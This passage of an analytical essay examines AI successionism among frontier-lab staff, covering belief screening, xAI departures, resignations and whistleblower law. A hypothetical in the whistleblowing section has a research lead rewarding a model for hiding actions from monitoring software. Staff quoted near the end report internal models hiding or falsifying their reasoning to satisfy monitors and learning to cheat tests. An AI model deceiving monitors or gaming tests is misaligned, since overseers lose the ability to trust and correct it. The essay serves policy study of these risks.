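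Dario Amodei is one of the executives Hendrycks names. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that, days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on labs and countries to cooperate to "pace" the most advanced AI. He could have written it for appearances, but Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the AI company leaders who now warn of extinction gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. Nothing in Amodei's call for a slower pace suggests that he would trade humanity for happy AIs, although a patient successionist might also want to go slowly to get the successor right.

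About two weeks after the essay appeared, Aaron Sibarium of the Washington Free Beacon used its title in the headline of an article about Anthropic staff. He begins with Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who helped write the rules for how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. In a 2025 blog post, Carlsmith argued that AIs might soon be conscious and that treating them as property could be a moral catastrophe comparable to slavery. He also wrote, "I'm not saying AI is slavery."

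Carlsmith accepts in his post that an AI's wellbeing could matter. That doesn't mean he thinks humans should give up their future for it, and Anthropic hired him to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. In September 2025 he gave a public lecture on solving the version of the alignment problem that he thinks has the highest stakes (Carlsmith 2025, *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*). In Field's survey, too, safety researchers were the group most inclined to think AIs might matter morally.

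Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, worries that concern for AI welfare might lead utilitarians at the labs to persuade policymakers to grant AI models moral standing, which would give an ethical excuse for neglecting human needs. Nobody would have to break a rule or want anyone to die. This is more plausible than a secret release of utilitarian AIs, but it would also happen in public, where opponents could argue back.

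### Would Eigenism protect humanity?

Hendrycks wants AIs to follow commonsense morality, and offers his own theory, Eigenism, as a formal version of it. An Eigenist cares about others in proportion to how closely they are connected to her. She may love her child more than a stranger and her own species more than an AI. Hendrycks presents this as a way to extend some moral consideration to AIs without letting them replace humans.

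Whether it prevents replacement depends on what counts as a connection. The AI company researcher who told Samuel that he was okay with humans not surviving gave an almost Eigenist reason, that the human spirit would live on in systems trained on human text. He did not mention how happy those systems would be.

Adelstein makes a similar objection in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. He argues that if moral concern depends on similarity, replacing everyone on Earth with beings more like oneself could count as an improvement, even if the new beings were less happy. An engineer who had spent years shaping an AI in her own image might find that it resembles her more than most people do.

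Adelstein also cites an appendix to Hendrycks's paper as saying that each person should matter to herself about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger. If he has read it correctly, eight billion strangers together would matter to her about 2% as much as she matters to herself. Hendrycks calls these numbers illustrative. But an executive who accepted anything close to them would have a strong reason to gamble with humanity for a chance at her own immortality. Egoists of this kind come first on Critch's list of people who accept extinction.

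### Government action against a belief

Hendrycks says the government should not let "extreme beliefs" guide AI development. He suggests it could step in to "block the influence of utilitarian insider threats" once AI can do much of the research itself, because labs will then depend less on particular employees. He doesn't explain how officials would identify a utilitarian or what they would do next.

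A government might ask lab staff whether they are utilitarian and remove those who say yes. In the United States, the First Amendment would make it very hard for the government to exclude people from a job for holding a moral theory, and the screening would probably not work anyway. Suppose 200 of a lab's 2,000 staff lean utilitarian and two of those would risk human extinction for the sake of AI. Those two have the most reason to lie. If they do, and half of the other 198 answer honestly, the government removes 99 harmless people and leaves both dangerous ones in place.

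Purging utilitarian staff might well make the lab less safe. Hendrycks himself says that effective altruists lead much of the work on alignment, so a purge would remove many of the people trying to keep AI under control.

A government that could screen for one belief would soon be asked to screen for others. In October 2026, less than a month after his first article, Sibarium (2026) criticised Anthropic's senior staff on different grounds in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, reporting that several of them do not believe in objective moral truths. He again cited Carlsmith, this time for conceding that an AI that turned the world into paperclips would do nothing wrong "in the eyes of the universe".

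That isn't utilitarianism, and it arguably gives a person less reason to sacrifice people he loves for the sake of total welfare across the universe. An official screening for unsuitable philosophers could still disqualify Carlsmith on either ground. Some religious believers look forward to the end of the world, and that belief alone does not bar them from working at nuclear power stations.

Calling utilitarian staff an "insider threat" makes screening them sound more natural than it is. The term usually refers to someone who misuses access, by stealing files or sabotaging a system. A company can forbid that without asking about anyone's ethics. Much of the influence that worries Hendrycks is authorised. A research lead who chooses one project over another with her manager's approval has broken no rule, whatever her moral views.

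Hendrycks has a stronger objection, which is that a small group with unusual values is shaping a technology that will affect everyone. This would be a fair complaint even if everyone in the group detested utilitarianism, and it also applies to Musk's plan to rely on an AI's curiosity. It is a reason to limit what a lab may do without public consent. Yonathan Arbel, also writing in AI Frontiers, proposes giving the government a right to pause AI, which would bind utilitarians, accelerationists and executives who only want to win.

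Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, criticises the movement for being too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. Regulators could address the ties to AI companies by requiring people to disclose their financial interests, without examining their views on wellbeing.

Even a lab with no utilitarians could help create the situation Hendrycks fears. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary egalitarian principles would be enough. If digital minds had an equal right to a basic income, they could multiply until each payment was too small to keep a human alive, and if they had the vote, they could soon outvote everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom suggest rules that a society might also want if people could copy themselves, such as requiring anyone who creates a new mind to post a bond for its upkeep, or to share a single vote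 with all their copies.

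## Hiring, dismissals and resignations

Hendrycks would like the government to decide whose beliefs may guide AI. For now, the labs decide whom to hire and dismiss, and employees decide when to leave. These decisions seem unlikely to filter out a successionist who keeps quiet. xAI parted with one who spoke up, but it also parted with people who had embarrassed it in other ways. Some employees have resigned because they think the labs are reckless, and each such resignation slightly raises the share of successionists among those who stay.

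### What a lab would learn from hiring

OpenAI's charter commits the company to making sure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic describes its mission as ensuring that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI. xAI's founding purpose was to understand the universe, which does not mention people. A successionist could honestly tell a recruiter that she supported most of these aims. She could want both to understand the universe and to see AI succeed humanity, and she might consider a transition safe if it produced a conscious and flourishing successor. OpenAI's wording is harder to reconcile with her view, unless she counts AI systems as humanity's descendants and therefore as part of humanity.

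An interview about values is more likely to reveal whether a candidate favours AI succession, but only if the interviewer asks the right question. If asked why she wants to work on AI, a candidate who favours succession can truthfully say that nothing more important is happening in the world and that she wants it to go well. The interviewer would learn more by asking whom it should go well for, though she could still give an acceptable but false answer.

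Asking applicants directly whether they would accept AI replacing humanity would identify only the candid ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants would accept it and 20 of them say so. Rejecting those 20 leaves 30 among 980, which lowers the share from 5% to about 3%. That helps, but the 30 who remain are the ones most willing to hide their opinion. A vaguer question, such as whether an AI's wellbeing could matter, would do more harm than good, because the safety researchers in Field's survey were the group most likely to say yes.

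Background checks typically cover criminal records, past jobs and qualifications, and a company worried about espionage may also look into foreign ties. None of these would reveal a candidate's beliefs about humanity's future, though a recruiter may come across them on social media. Michael Druggan says he lost his job at xAI over his posts about AI on X. Someone who later searched his X account for a quotation estimated that 95% of it was about bodybuilding and gave up.

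The labs' choices suggest that they hire with little regard to whether someone favours AI succession. DeepMind hired Sutton two years after he had asked an audience whether humanity's end would be so bad. xAI hired Druggan, and people from three frontier labs attended Faggella's New York symposium. None of this shows that a lab prefers successionists. If any lab does favour them, it is most likely because friends recommend one another, much as AI Frontiers alleges that effective altruists at AI companies favoured fellow utilitarians. Such a preference could be unwritten and even unconscious.

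### Michael Druggan's departure from xAI

In July 2025 Druggan argued on X about what superintelligence would mean for people. According to a reader's later transcription of the exchange, he wrote that it was "ok" for humans to "pass the torch to the new most intelligent species in the known universe". When someone answered that they would prefer their child to live, Druggan replied, "Selfish tbh". Another critic accused him of regarding human extinction as an upside. He denied it and said that in his ideal future humans would coexist peacefully with superintelligence, but he believed superintelligence was so valuable that it was "a risk worth taking".

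Judging by those words, Druggan is a qualified successionist, since he accepts that AI may replace humanity but would rather it didn't. Hendrycks's essay classifies him under accelerationism. But Hendrycks also fears that utilitarians who want everyone to live might still risk everyone's lives for something they value more, and the reason Druggan gave resembles that gamble.

Short posts are a poor guide to a view like this. Readers disagreed about another of his remarks, about who would make the important decisions once superintelligence existed. Some thought he was welcoming that world. Others thought he was only describing it, and that he was obviously right, since humans would be far too slow to stay in charge of an economy run by machines. An employer who saw only "Selfish tbh" might not have tried to work out whether he was welcoming such a world or just describing it.

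Soon after the argument, Druggan announced that he no longer worked at xAI because of "things I posted on this account relating to my stance on AI philosophy". The wording suggests that he was either dismissed or pressured to resign, but doesn't indicate which. Neither the announcement nor Hendrycks's essay, which calls him an xAI employee, describes his work there. Whether xAI lost someone who could have changed what its models learned depends on whether he had access to training, for example by writing the code that scores a model's answers during post-training.

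### Other exits from xAI

Five months earlier, Benjamin De Kraker had left xAI over a far less alarming post. De Kraker, who worked on the company's Human Data Team, published a ranking of AI models for writing code in February 2025. He put three OpenAI models at the top and placed Grok 3, which xAI had not yet released, just below them with the note "expected, tbd". Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced to* (2025) reproduces his account of what followed. xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, on the grounds that he had acknowledged that Grok 3 existed, although the company and Musk had already discussed the model in public. De Kraker refused and resigned, and Musk replied "That's weird" to his announcement.

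De Kraker suspected that his real offence was failing to put Grok 3 first. In Futurism's *Poster's Paradise* he describes himself as a "low-level employee" who still hoped that Musk and xAI would win. His post had nothing to do with the future of humanity. Since xAI was willing to push him out over a ranking of coding tools, it would not have needed to object to successionism to part with a man who had called a stranger selfish for wanting a child to live. De Kraker's case also shows how little "resigned" can mean, since xAI had told him that it would fire him otherwise.

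Sulaiman Ghori's exit fits the same explanation. Ghori, an xAI engineer, left after describing the company's workings on a podcast, according to International Business Times UK's *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job*. He had said that one person with about 20 AI agents was rebuilding xAI's main production systems, and that colleagues sometimes asked him whether a member of his team was off that day when the employee was an AI. He sounded proud of most of this, but companies rarely want engineers to explain their internal systems publicly without permission.

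If xAI parted with Druggan because his public statements embarrassed it, the company would keep a successionist who said nothing in public. If it objects to the view itself, it would also part with someone who defended succession only in private. Druggan's case is consistent with either policy, because he held the view and expressed it publicly. Embarrassment seems the more likely reason, given how xAI treated De Kraker and Ghori. Fifteen months after Druggan left, Musk, who owns the company, himself called the spread of superintelligence to the stars a success for a "biological bootloader".

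Dismissals can also remove people who would resist a successionist. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025 for repeatedly complaining that it was neglecting safety as it developed Grok. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim says he was fired shortly before he was due to give xAI's leaders a presentation on safety problems.

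Other former xAI employees suggest that staff had reason to keep their opinions to themselves. The Decoder quotes one as saying "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants" and another as saying that xAI had no safety at all. People who leave on bad terms may exaggerate, but anyone at xAI who saw Druggan, De Kraker and Ghori leave would have learned to be careful about what they said, whatever they thought about AI.

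Some people apparently stayed interested in AI succession but became more careful. People from xAI attended the New York symposium about two months after Druggan's departure, and according to Vox, the guests knew that the view was taboo. Hendrycks suggests that accelerationists at AI companies may keep quiet in public "and possibly also in their work". Silence would limit their influence, because it is hard to win colleagues over to a plan without mentioning its purpose. It would also protect them, because colleagues have little reason to scrutinise the projects of someone who seems to share their goals. A company would therefore probably find them harder to manage than someone like Druggan, who stated his views publicly.

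### Whether the work changes people's minds

Hiring would matter less if people came to favour succession after they joined. Jan Kulveit's account of how AI builders might talk themselves into this view implies that the work itself pushes some staff towards it. The pressure begins with what he calls the builder's dilemma, in which people who want to be the heroes of their own stories are speeding up a technology they know may be catastrophic.

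Kulveit lists further sources of discomfort. People find it sad to imagine machines making human achievement obsolete, and frightening to think about extinction. They also want to be on the winning side, and have learned from a few centuries of experience to expect technology to improve life. He argues that ideas which relieve this discomfort will spread whether or not they are true. He expects the pressure to be strongest near the arrival of AI that matches humans, and among people with close social ties to those building it.

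A successionist belief relieves nearly all of this discomfort at once, and Kulveit shows that the ideas behind it already circulate. The idea that humans are cruel and irrational apes comes from ordinary misanthropy, and the idea that favouring one's own kind is bigotry comes from the civil-rights tradition. Scientists such as Hans Moravec and Richard Sutton describe AI systems as humanity's children, and many political ideologies include the belief that history has a direction. An engineer who combines these ideas can keep the same job and stop feeling guilty about it, because she now believes she is helping with the next stage of evolution. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* adds that chatbots may spread milder versions of the idea, such as talk of partnership between humans and AI. If so, lab staff would be heavily exposed, because they use these systems constantly.

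Kulveit presents successionism as a "less common" result of this search for comfort, and other lab employees have found comfort in different ways. Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, told an interviewer that AI would leave nearly everyone permanently unemployable and dependent on welfare. He agreed that people "should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI", but said, "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) thinks this detachment may come naturally to a small group of similar people racing to build something they believe will bring utopia. Lin was talking about jobs and did not cast himself as a hero, so he is not an example of a successionist, but his case shows that living among like-minded people can make a troubling belief bearable without any change of philosophy.

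Kulveit's argument is a hypothesis, and critics have found two weaknesses in it. First, a similar story could explain almost any belief. People might be drawn to the idea that AI will kill everyone because it makes them feel they have secret, momentous knowledge, but that wouldn't make the idea false. Second, many successionists may never have felt the discomfort, since someone who has always assumed that progress is good could adopt the view cheerfully. Kulveit replies that questions about ultimate value are so hard that clever people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly any answer, and so tend to choose one that suits them. That seems right as a general warning, but it does not show how often this happens at a lab.

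A lab could find out by asking the same employees the same anonymous questions when they join and every year afterwards. If Kulveit is right, people who train the most capable models should drift further towards accepting succession than people in the same company's legal or finance departments, and the drift should speed up as the models approach human ability. The survey would have to follow individuals, because the percentage of successionists could rise without anyone changing their mind if other people left.

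### Resignations and who remains

Quitting is another way to escape the builder's dilemma. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that two of his colleagues backed parts of his account while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

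If Marks is right, being close to the technology does not generally make people comfortable with it, at least at Anthropic. That counts against the simplest version of Kulveit's hypothesis, in which the people nearest the work talk themselves out of their fears. It is compatible with his fuller account, because a worried senior researcher can still take comfort in thinking that careful people should build AI. Anthropic also evidently let Hubinger and Marks say publicly that its product might kill everyone, whereas xAI did not accept staff welcoming human extinction.

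By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026) in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio's essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) urged others to leave too. Many had already left xAI. The blogger thezvi reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that its former safety team has gone.

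Departures like these can raise the share of remaining staff who would accept AI replacing humanity. If 50 of a lab's 1,000 staff hold this view and 200 of the others resign over safety, the share rises from 5% to 6.25% (50 of 800). The effect can be larger in a small team. If two people in a team of 50 hold this view and 30 of the others leave, the share rises from 4% to 10%.

The proportional growth in the successionists' share depends only on the fraction of staff who leave. The share grows by a quarter if a fifth leave and doubles only if half leave. These figures also assume the worst case, in which no successionist resigns. If 10 of the 200 had been successionists, the share would have stayed at 5%.

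If 5% of the 200 replacements were successionists, hiring them would undo some of the change, leaving the lab with 60 successionists among 1,000 staff, or 6%. But the warnings that accompanied the resignations might put off cautious applicants. If 10% of the new hires were successionists, the lab would have 70, or 7%. Dismissing the occasional advocate has little effect by comparison. Removing one person like Druggan from the original 1,000 would lower the share from 5% to 4.9%, and after the 200 resignations the lab would have to part with ten or eleven successionists to return to 5%.

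Even if the successionists' share of that small team rises from 4% to 10%, their number stays the same, and two people out of 20 would still be outvoted. The number of colleagues who would object to a dangerous plan matters more. Suppose ten of the original 50 would refuse to approve a release they thought unsafe. If all ten stay, they make up half of the remaining 20 and would strongly resist a reckless proposal. If all ten are among the 30 who leave, nobody remains who would refuse. The successionists' share is 10% in both cases. A lab that loses its most cautious people therefore becomes easier for anyone to push in a dangerous direction, including a manager who only wants to beat a competitor to market.

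### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

A researcher deciding whether to follow Bengio's advice has to weigh that loss against what leaving might achieve. People who can train frontier models are scarce, so a lab that loses enough of them may have to slow down. Leaving also attracts public attention that a memo to a manager would not. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how Coxon's post turned a specialist debate into an urgent question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people.

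Staying can also do harm if the safety work is for show. According to thezvi, Musk responded to the loss of xAI's safety team by saying that such teams are powerless and exist to reassure outsiders. Where that is true, a conscientious researcher who stays lends her reputation to a company that ignores her advice, and the public would be better informed if she left. If Kulveit is right about the pressure on people close to the work, someone who stays to restrain the company could also gradually lose the convictions she needs to do so.

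The first argument for staying at a lab is access. An employee can see a test result that worries her and ask for another test before release, whereas a former employee may never hear about the result. Alignment research on the most capable models also requires access to them, which the labs control. If she leaves, her replacement will probably care less about safety than she does. Kulveit includes the belief that one must be "close to the game to advance safety" among the thoughts people use to ease their consciences, though the belief may also be true.

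People who stay keep some bargaining power as well. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees helped bring Sam Altman back by threatening to leave together, which they could do only because they still worked there. Hubinger and Marks strengthened Coxon's warning for a similar reason. Anthropic might have dismissed one departing researcher's complaints, but dismissing those of its own head of alignment science would have been awkward.

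Whether to stay at a lab or leave seems to depend mostly on whether the lab listens. A researcher has good reason to stay if she can name a release she delayed or a test the lab ran because she objected, but not if she has spent two years writing warnings that nobody acted on. xAI's former safety staff may well have been in the latter position. People who decide to leave would probably achieve more by leaving as a group, after telling the company what would change their minds. When cautious people leave one at a time, the lab can replace each of them without changing anything, and those who remain have fewer allies. Speaking out from inside is also risky, and the risk depends partly on how well the law protects employees who report dangers.

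## Internal dissent and whistleblowing

No current whistleblower law protects an employee for reporting only that a colleague said AI should replace humanity. These laws protect people who disclose broken rules or serious dangers, and an opinion is neither. If the colleague acts on the opinion, the employee's protection depends on what the colleague did and whether the company approved it.

A hypothetical research lead at a California lab favours AI succession and thinks it wrong to give AI systems an off switch. He tells his team over lunch that humanity's end would be no tragedy. With his manager's approval, he moves computing time from shutdown research to coding. He drops a test of whether the model resists shutdown, although the company promised in its published safety plan to run it. Then he secretly edits the post-training scoring code to give the model more reward when it hides its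 actions from monitoring software.

A colleague who noticed all this would be safest reporting the dropped test, because California law requires the largest labs to follow their published plans. She could probably also report the edited code if she could show how much damage it might do. The lunch remark and the approved change of priorities normally wouldn't be reportable on their own, though they might help an investigator understand the rest.

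### What the law lets staff report

Three sets of rules matter most to the people who work at frontier labs.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Whistleblower protection applies since August 2026 | Still a bill in August 2026 |
| Who may report | Any employee, for breaches of law; only staff responsible for critical safety risks, for dangers that break no law | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Employees; a version attached to the defence bill adds contractors |
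| What they may report | Breaches of law, including false safety statements; danger of a catastrophe | Breaches of the Act | Breaches of law; a "substantial and specific" danger to the public |
| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate | The company, national authorities or the EU's AI Office; in some cases the public | Congress, the Justice Department or a manager |

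SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and must not make materially false statements about it. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, xAI and OpenAI were the only companies publicly known in January 2026 to have trained a model that large, and only OpenAI also met the revenue threshold.

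The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

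As LawAI points out, this definition leaves out any cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs a model to commit, whatever its scale. This gap matters if the danger is a person at the lab. An engineer who secretly trains a model to escape the company's control still creates a reportable risk, because the model would be evading its developer. But if the owner orders the same training, the model is arguably doing what its developer wants. A colleague who reported this would have to argue instead that the model would commit crimes with nobody overseeing it. She might well be right, but she would be risking her job on an untested reading of the statute.

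SB 53 treats tampering similarly. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but an unauthorised change to a model's weights counts as one only after it has caused death, injury or loss of property. A change that the owner authorised does not count under that heading. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that counts even before any such harm occurs, as long as the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

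Only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents may report a danger that breaks no law. A court could read that phrase to include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. It might exclude the engineer who sits beside the research lead and reads his code every day. The law does not cover contractors at all, although labs often hire them to attack a model in search of weaknesses.

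European law covers more people. Breaches of the AI Act fall under the EU's general whistleblower directive, which protects contractors, trainees and shareholders as well as employees. They can report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises the makers of the most capable models. The office has run an anonymous online reporting tool since November 2025. Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects people who go public if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger is imminent. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer employed in San Francisco could send the AI Office a tip and still have little protection if her employer dismissed her for it.

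The federal bill would help that engineer more. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health and labour committee, according to the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). A worker who suffers retaliation could win back the job and collect double the lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, but the bill was still in committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

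The bill would let an employee report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security, including one that came from a person's instructions. It sets no threshold of 50 victims. A person's belief that AI should inherit the Earth is not a specific danger, so the employee would still have to point to something that person had done or was about to do.

### Whether anyone would act on a report

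SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal channel through which safety staff can report anonymously. The company must give the person who reports monthly updates and share the reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses, according to the statute's text on FindLaw.

That exception would be useful against a research director who was one of the officers, but less so against a controlling owner, because the remaining recipients owe their positions to him. LawAI thinks companies could often work out who made an anonymous report, since few people have access to the channel, and nothing in the law expressly stops them from trying.

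Officials outside the company may lack the power to act on an employee's report. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and the state's emergency office, which receives the incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The colleague who reports the dropped shutdown test could expect an official to look into it, since the company has broken its legal duty to follow its plan. If she reports a lawful decision that she thinks could kill thousands, the official may be unable to do anything, even if they agree with her.

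SB 53 is stronger on retaliation. Once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can also block the company's action while the case continues. These protections matter more than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

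The shifted burden of proof matters because companies can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and that remaining employees learn from the example.

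### Acting against the belief itself

A lab might prefer to dismiss the research lead after the lunch remark rather than wait for him to do something reportable. In most of the United States it could, because private employees there usually work "at will", meaning an employer may dismiss them for any reason that no law forbids.

California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, or to use the threat of dismissal to make them take up or abandon a political cause. In a 1979 case about a telephone company's treatment of gay workers, the state's Supreme Court read "political activity" to include promoting a cause as well as a candidate. A successionist who campaigned against a law to pause AI development would have a good claim to protection. The claim would be weaker if he had only told colleagues that he would not mind human extinction, since he was not asking anyone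 to vote or legislate. Michael Druggan says he lost his job at xAI because of his posts, and a claim based on posts like his would fall somewhere in between. No court appears to have ruled on successionism under these provisions.

An employee who favours AI succession might also argue that his belief is a religion. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission counts sincere moral convictions as religious if a person holds them as strongly as traditional religious views. A member of a church devoted to an AI godhead would find this easier to argue than an engineer whose belief came from reading essays.

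Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, protects philosophical beliefs directly. Under the Equality Act 2010 an employer may not discriminate against someone for a belief that passes a five-part test, which a tribunal set out in 2009 in the case of Tim Nicholson, whose employer had made him redundant and who held strong convictions about climate change:

1. The person genuinely holds the belief.
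2. It is a belief, and not merely an opinion based on the information available at present.
3. It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
4. It is reasonably cogent, serious and coherent.
5. It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and not in conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

The claim that "AI will replace us by 2050" would probably fail the second part, because it is a forecast that new information could overturn. Successionists often pair it with the claim that "a conscious machine's flourishing matters as much as a human's", which looks much more like a belief.

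Most of the argument would be about the fifth part. A belief that everyone alive should die to make room for machines conflicts directly with the right to life. But in 2021 an appeal tribunal held that this part excludes only the most extreme views, comparable to Nazism or totalitarianism, so a hope that humanity will choose over several centuries to hand the world to its AI descendants might well pass. No British tribunal appears to have decided such a case, and the outcome would probably depend on which version of successionism the employee held.

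If the belief passed, DeepMind could not safely dismiss him for holding it, and moving him off safety work just for that could also count as discrimination. It could still respond proportionately to how he expressed the belief, for instance if he harassed colleagues with children. His belief would not protect him if he edited the scoring code without permission.

The law in Britain, and to a lesser extent in California, pushes labs towards monitoring what people do. Reviewing every change to the scoring code, for example, could catch a successionist, a foreign spy or a careless engineer.

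### How dissent has worked so far

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk. After press coverage, the company removed the clause from its standard exit papers, released most former staff from it, and later published a policy on raising concerns that included an anonymous hotline.

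In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former lab employees published an open letter asking AI companies to stop banning criticism over risk. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, according to The Hill. The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. SB 53 partly addresses their concerns by forbidding frontier developers from making contracts that stop safety staff from reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities, but it does not void general agreements to stay silent towards the press.

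Two years later, a much larger group of 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). They included Dario Amodei and two of his co-founders at Anthropic, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

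A petition that the boss helped to write is weak evidence of what happens to staff who defy him. Even so, 267 signatories, nearly a quarter of the total, stayed anonymous although two of the largest employers had backed the petition, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Some may have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers, and the share is lower than in 2024, when six of thirteen signatories were anonymous. But people who won't put their names to their own chief executive's position seem unlikely to accuse a senior colleague of working against humanity.

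The petition suggests that a colleague who favours AI succession would have many opponents. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed it, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must slow the race "to survive". Few people who agree with him would help with a plan to replace humanity if they recognised it as one.

Devin Kim's lawsuit alleges that his safety objections got no further than the supervisor they concerned. Kim sued xAI and its parent SpaceX in a California court in June 2026, saying xAI had dismissed him in September 2025 for pressing it on safety. He says Elon Musk expected xAI to test its models properly, but his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions, rejected the safeguards Kim proposed and fired him before he could brief the company's leaders. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment,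 according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), and no court has yet tested the claims.

Nothing in the reported complaint concerns Ba's views about humanity's future, and a manager in a hurry could have done everything Kim describes. But if Kim is right, one executive between the owner and the engineers was able to set aside the owner's safety instructions and remove the person who was about to tell others. A successionist in that post could do the same, and people could easily mistake the motive for haste.

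Kim alleges in his complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that the company would commit unlawful acts, from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. The law probably explains this odd wording. When xAI dismissed him, California protected employees who reported illegal acts but not those who reported only danger, so his lawyers had to present his safety warnings as warnings about lawbreaking. Under SB 53, a safety engineer who raised the same concerns today could simply say that he feared a catastrophe.

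Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs, so he has a professional interest in the subject as well as a grievance. In October 2026 a former xAI engineer, almost certainly Kim, also told a New York City Council hearing about safety risks in Grok and his dismissal (Kang 2026, *xAI Safety*).

Other employees have gone to journalists. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that many staff no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety. They are anonymous, probably because SB 53 does not expressly protect any of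 them for talking to a reporter.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security. Its spokesperson added that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is especially true if the threat is an employee. Outside researchers and customers can find strange behaviour in a released model, but if the labs keep their best models internal, as some of their staff suggest, only that employee's colleagues could notice it.

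Those colleagues may also misread what they see. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it to satisfy their monitors. A year or two ago, engineers might have suspected tampering if a model deceived its monitors. Now they would reasonably blame ordinary training, which rewards a model for passing tests and sometimes teaches it to cheat. They would therefore be less likely to suspect the research lead who edited the scoring code.

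### Safety teams and outside auditors

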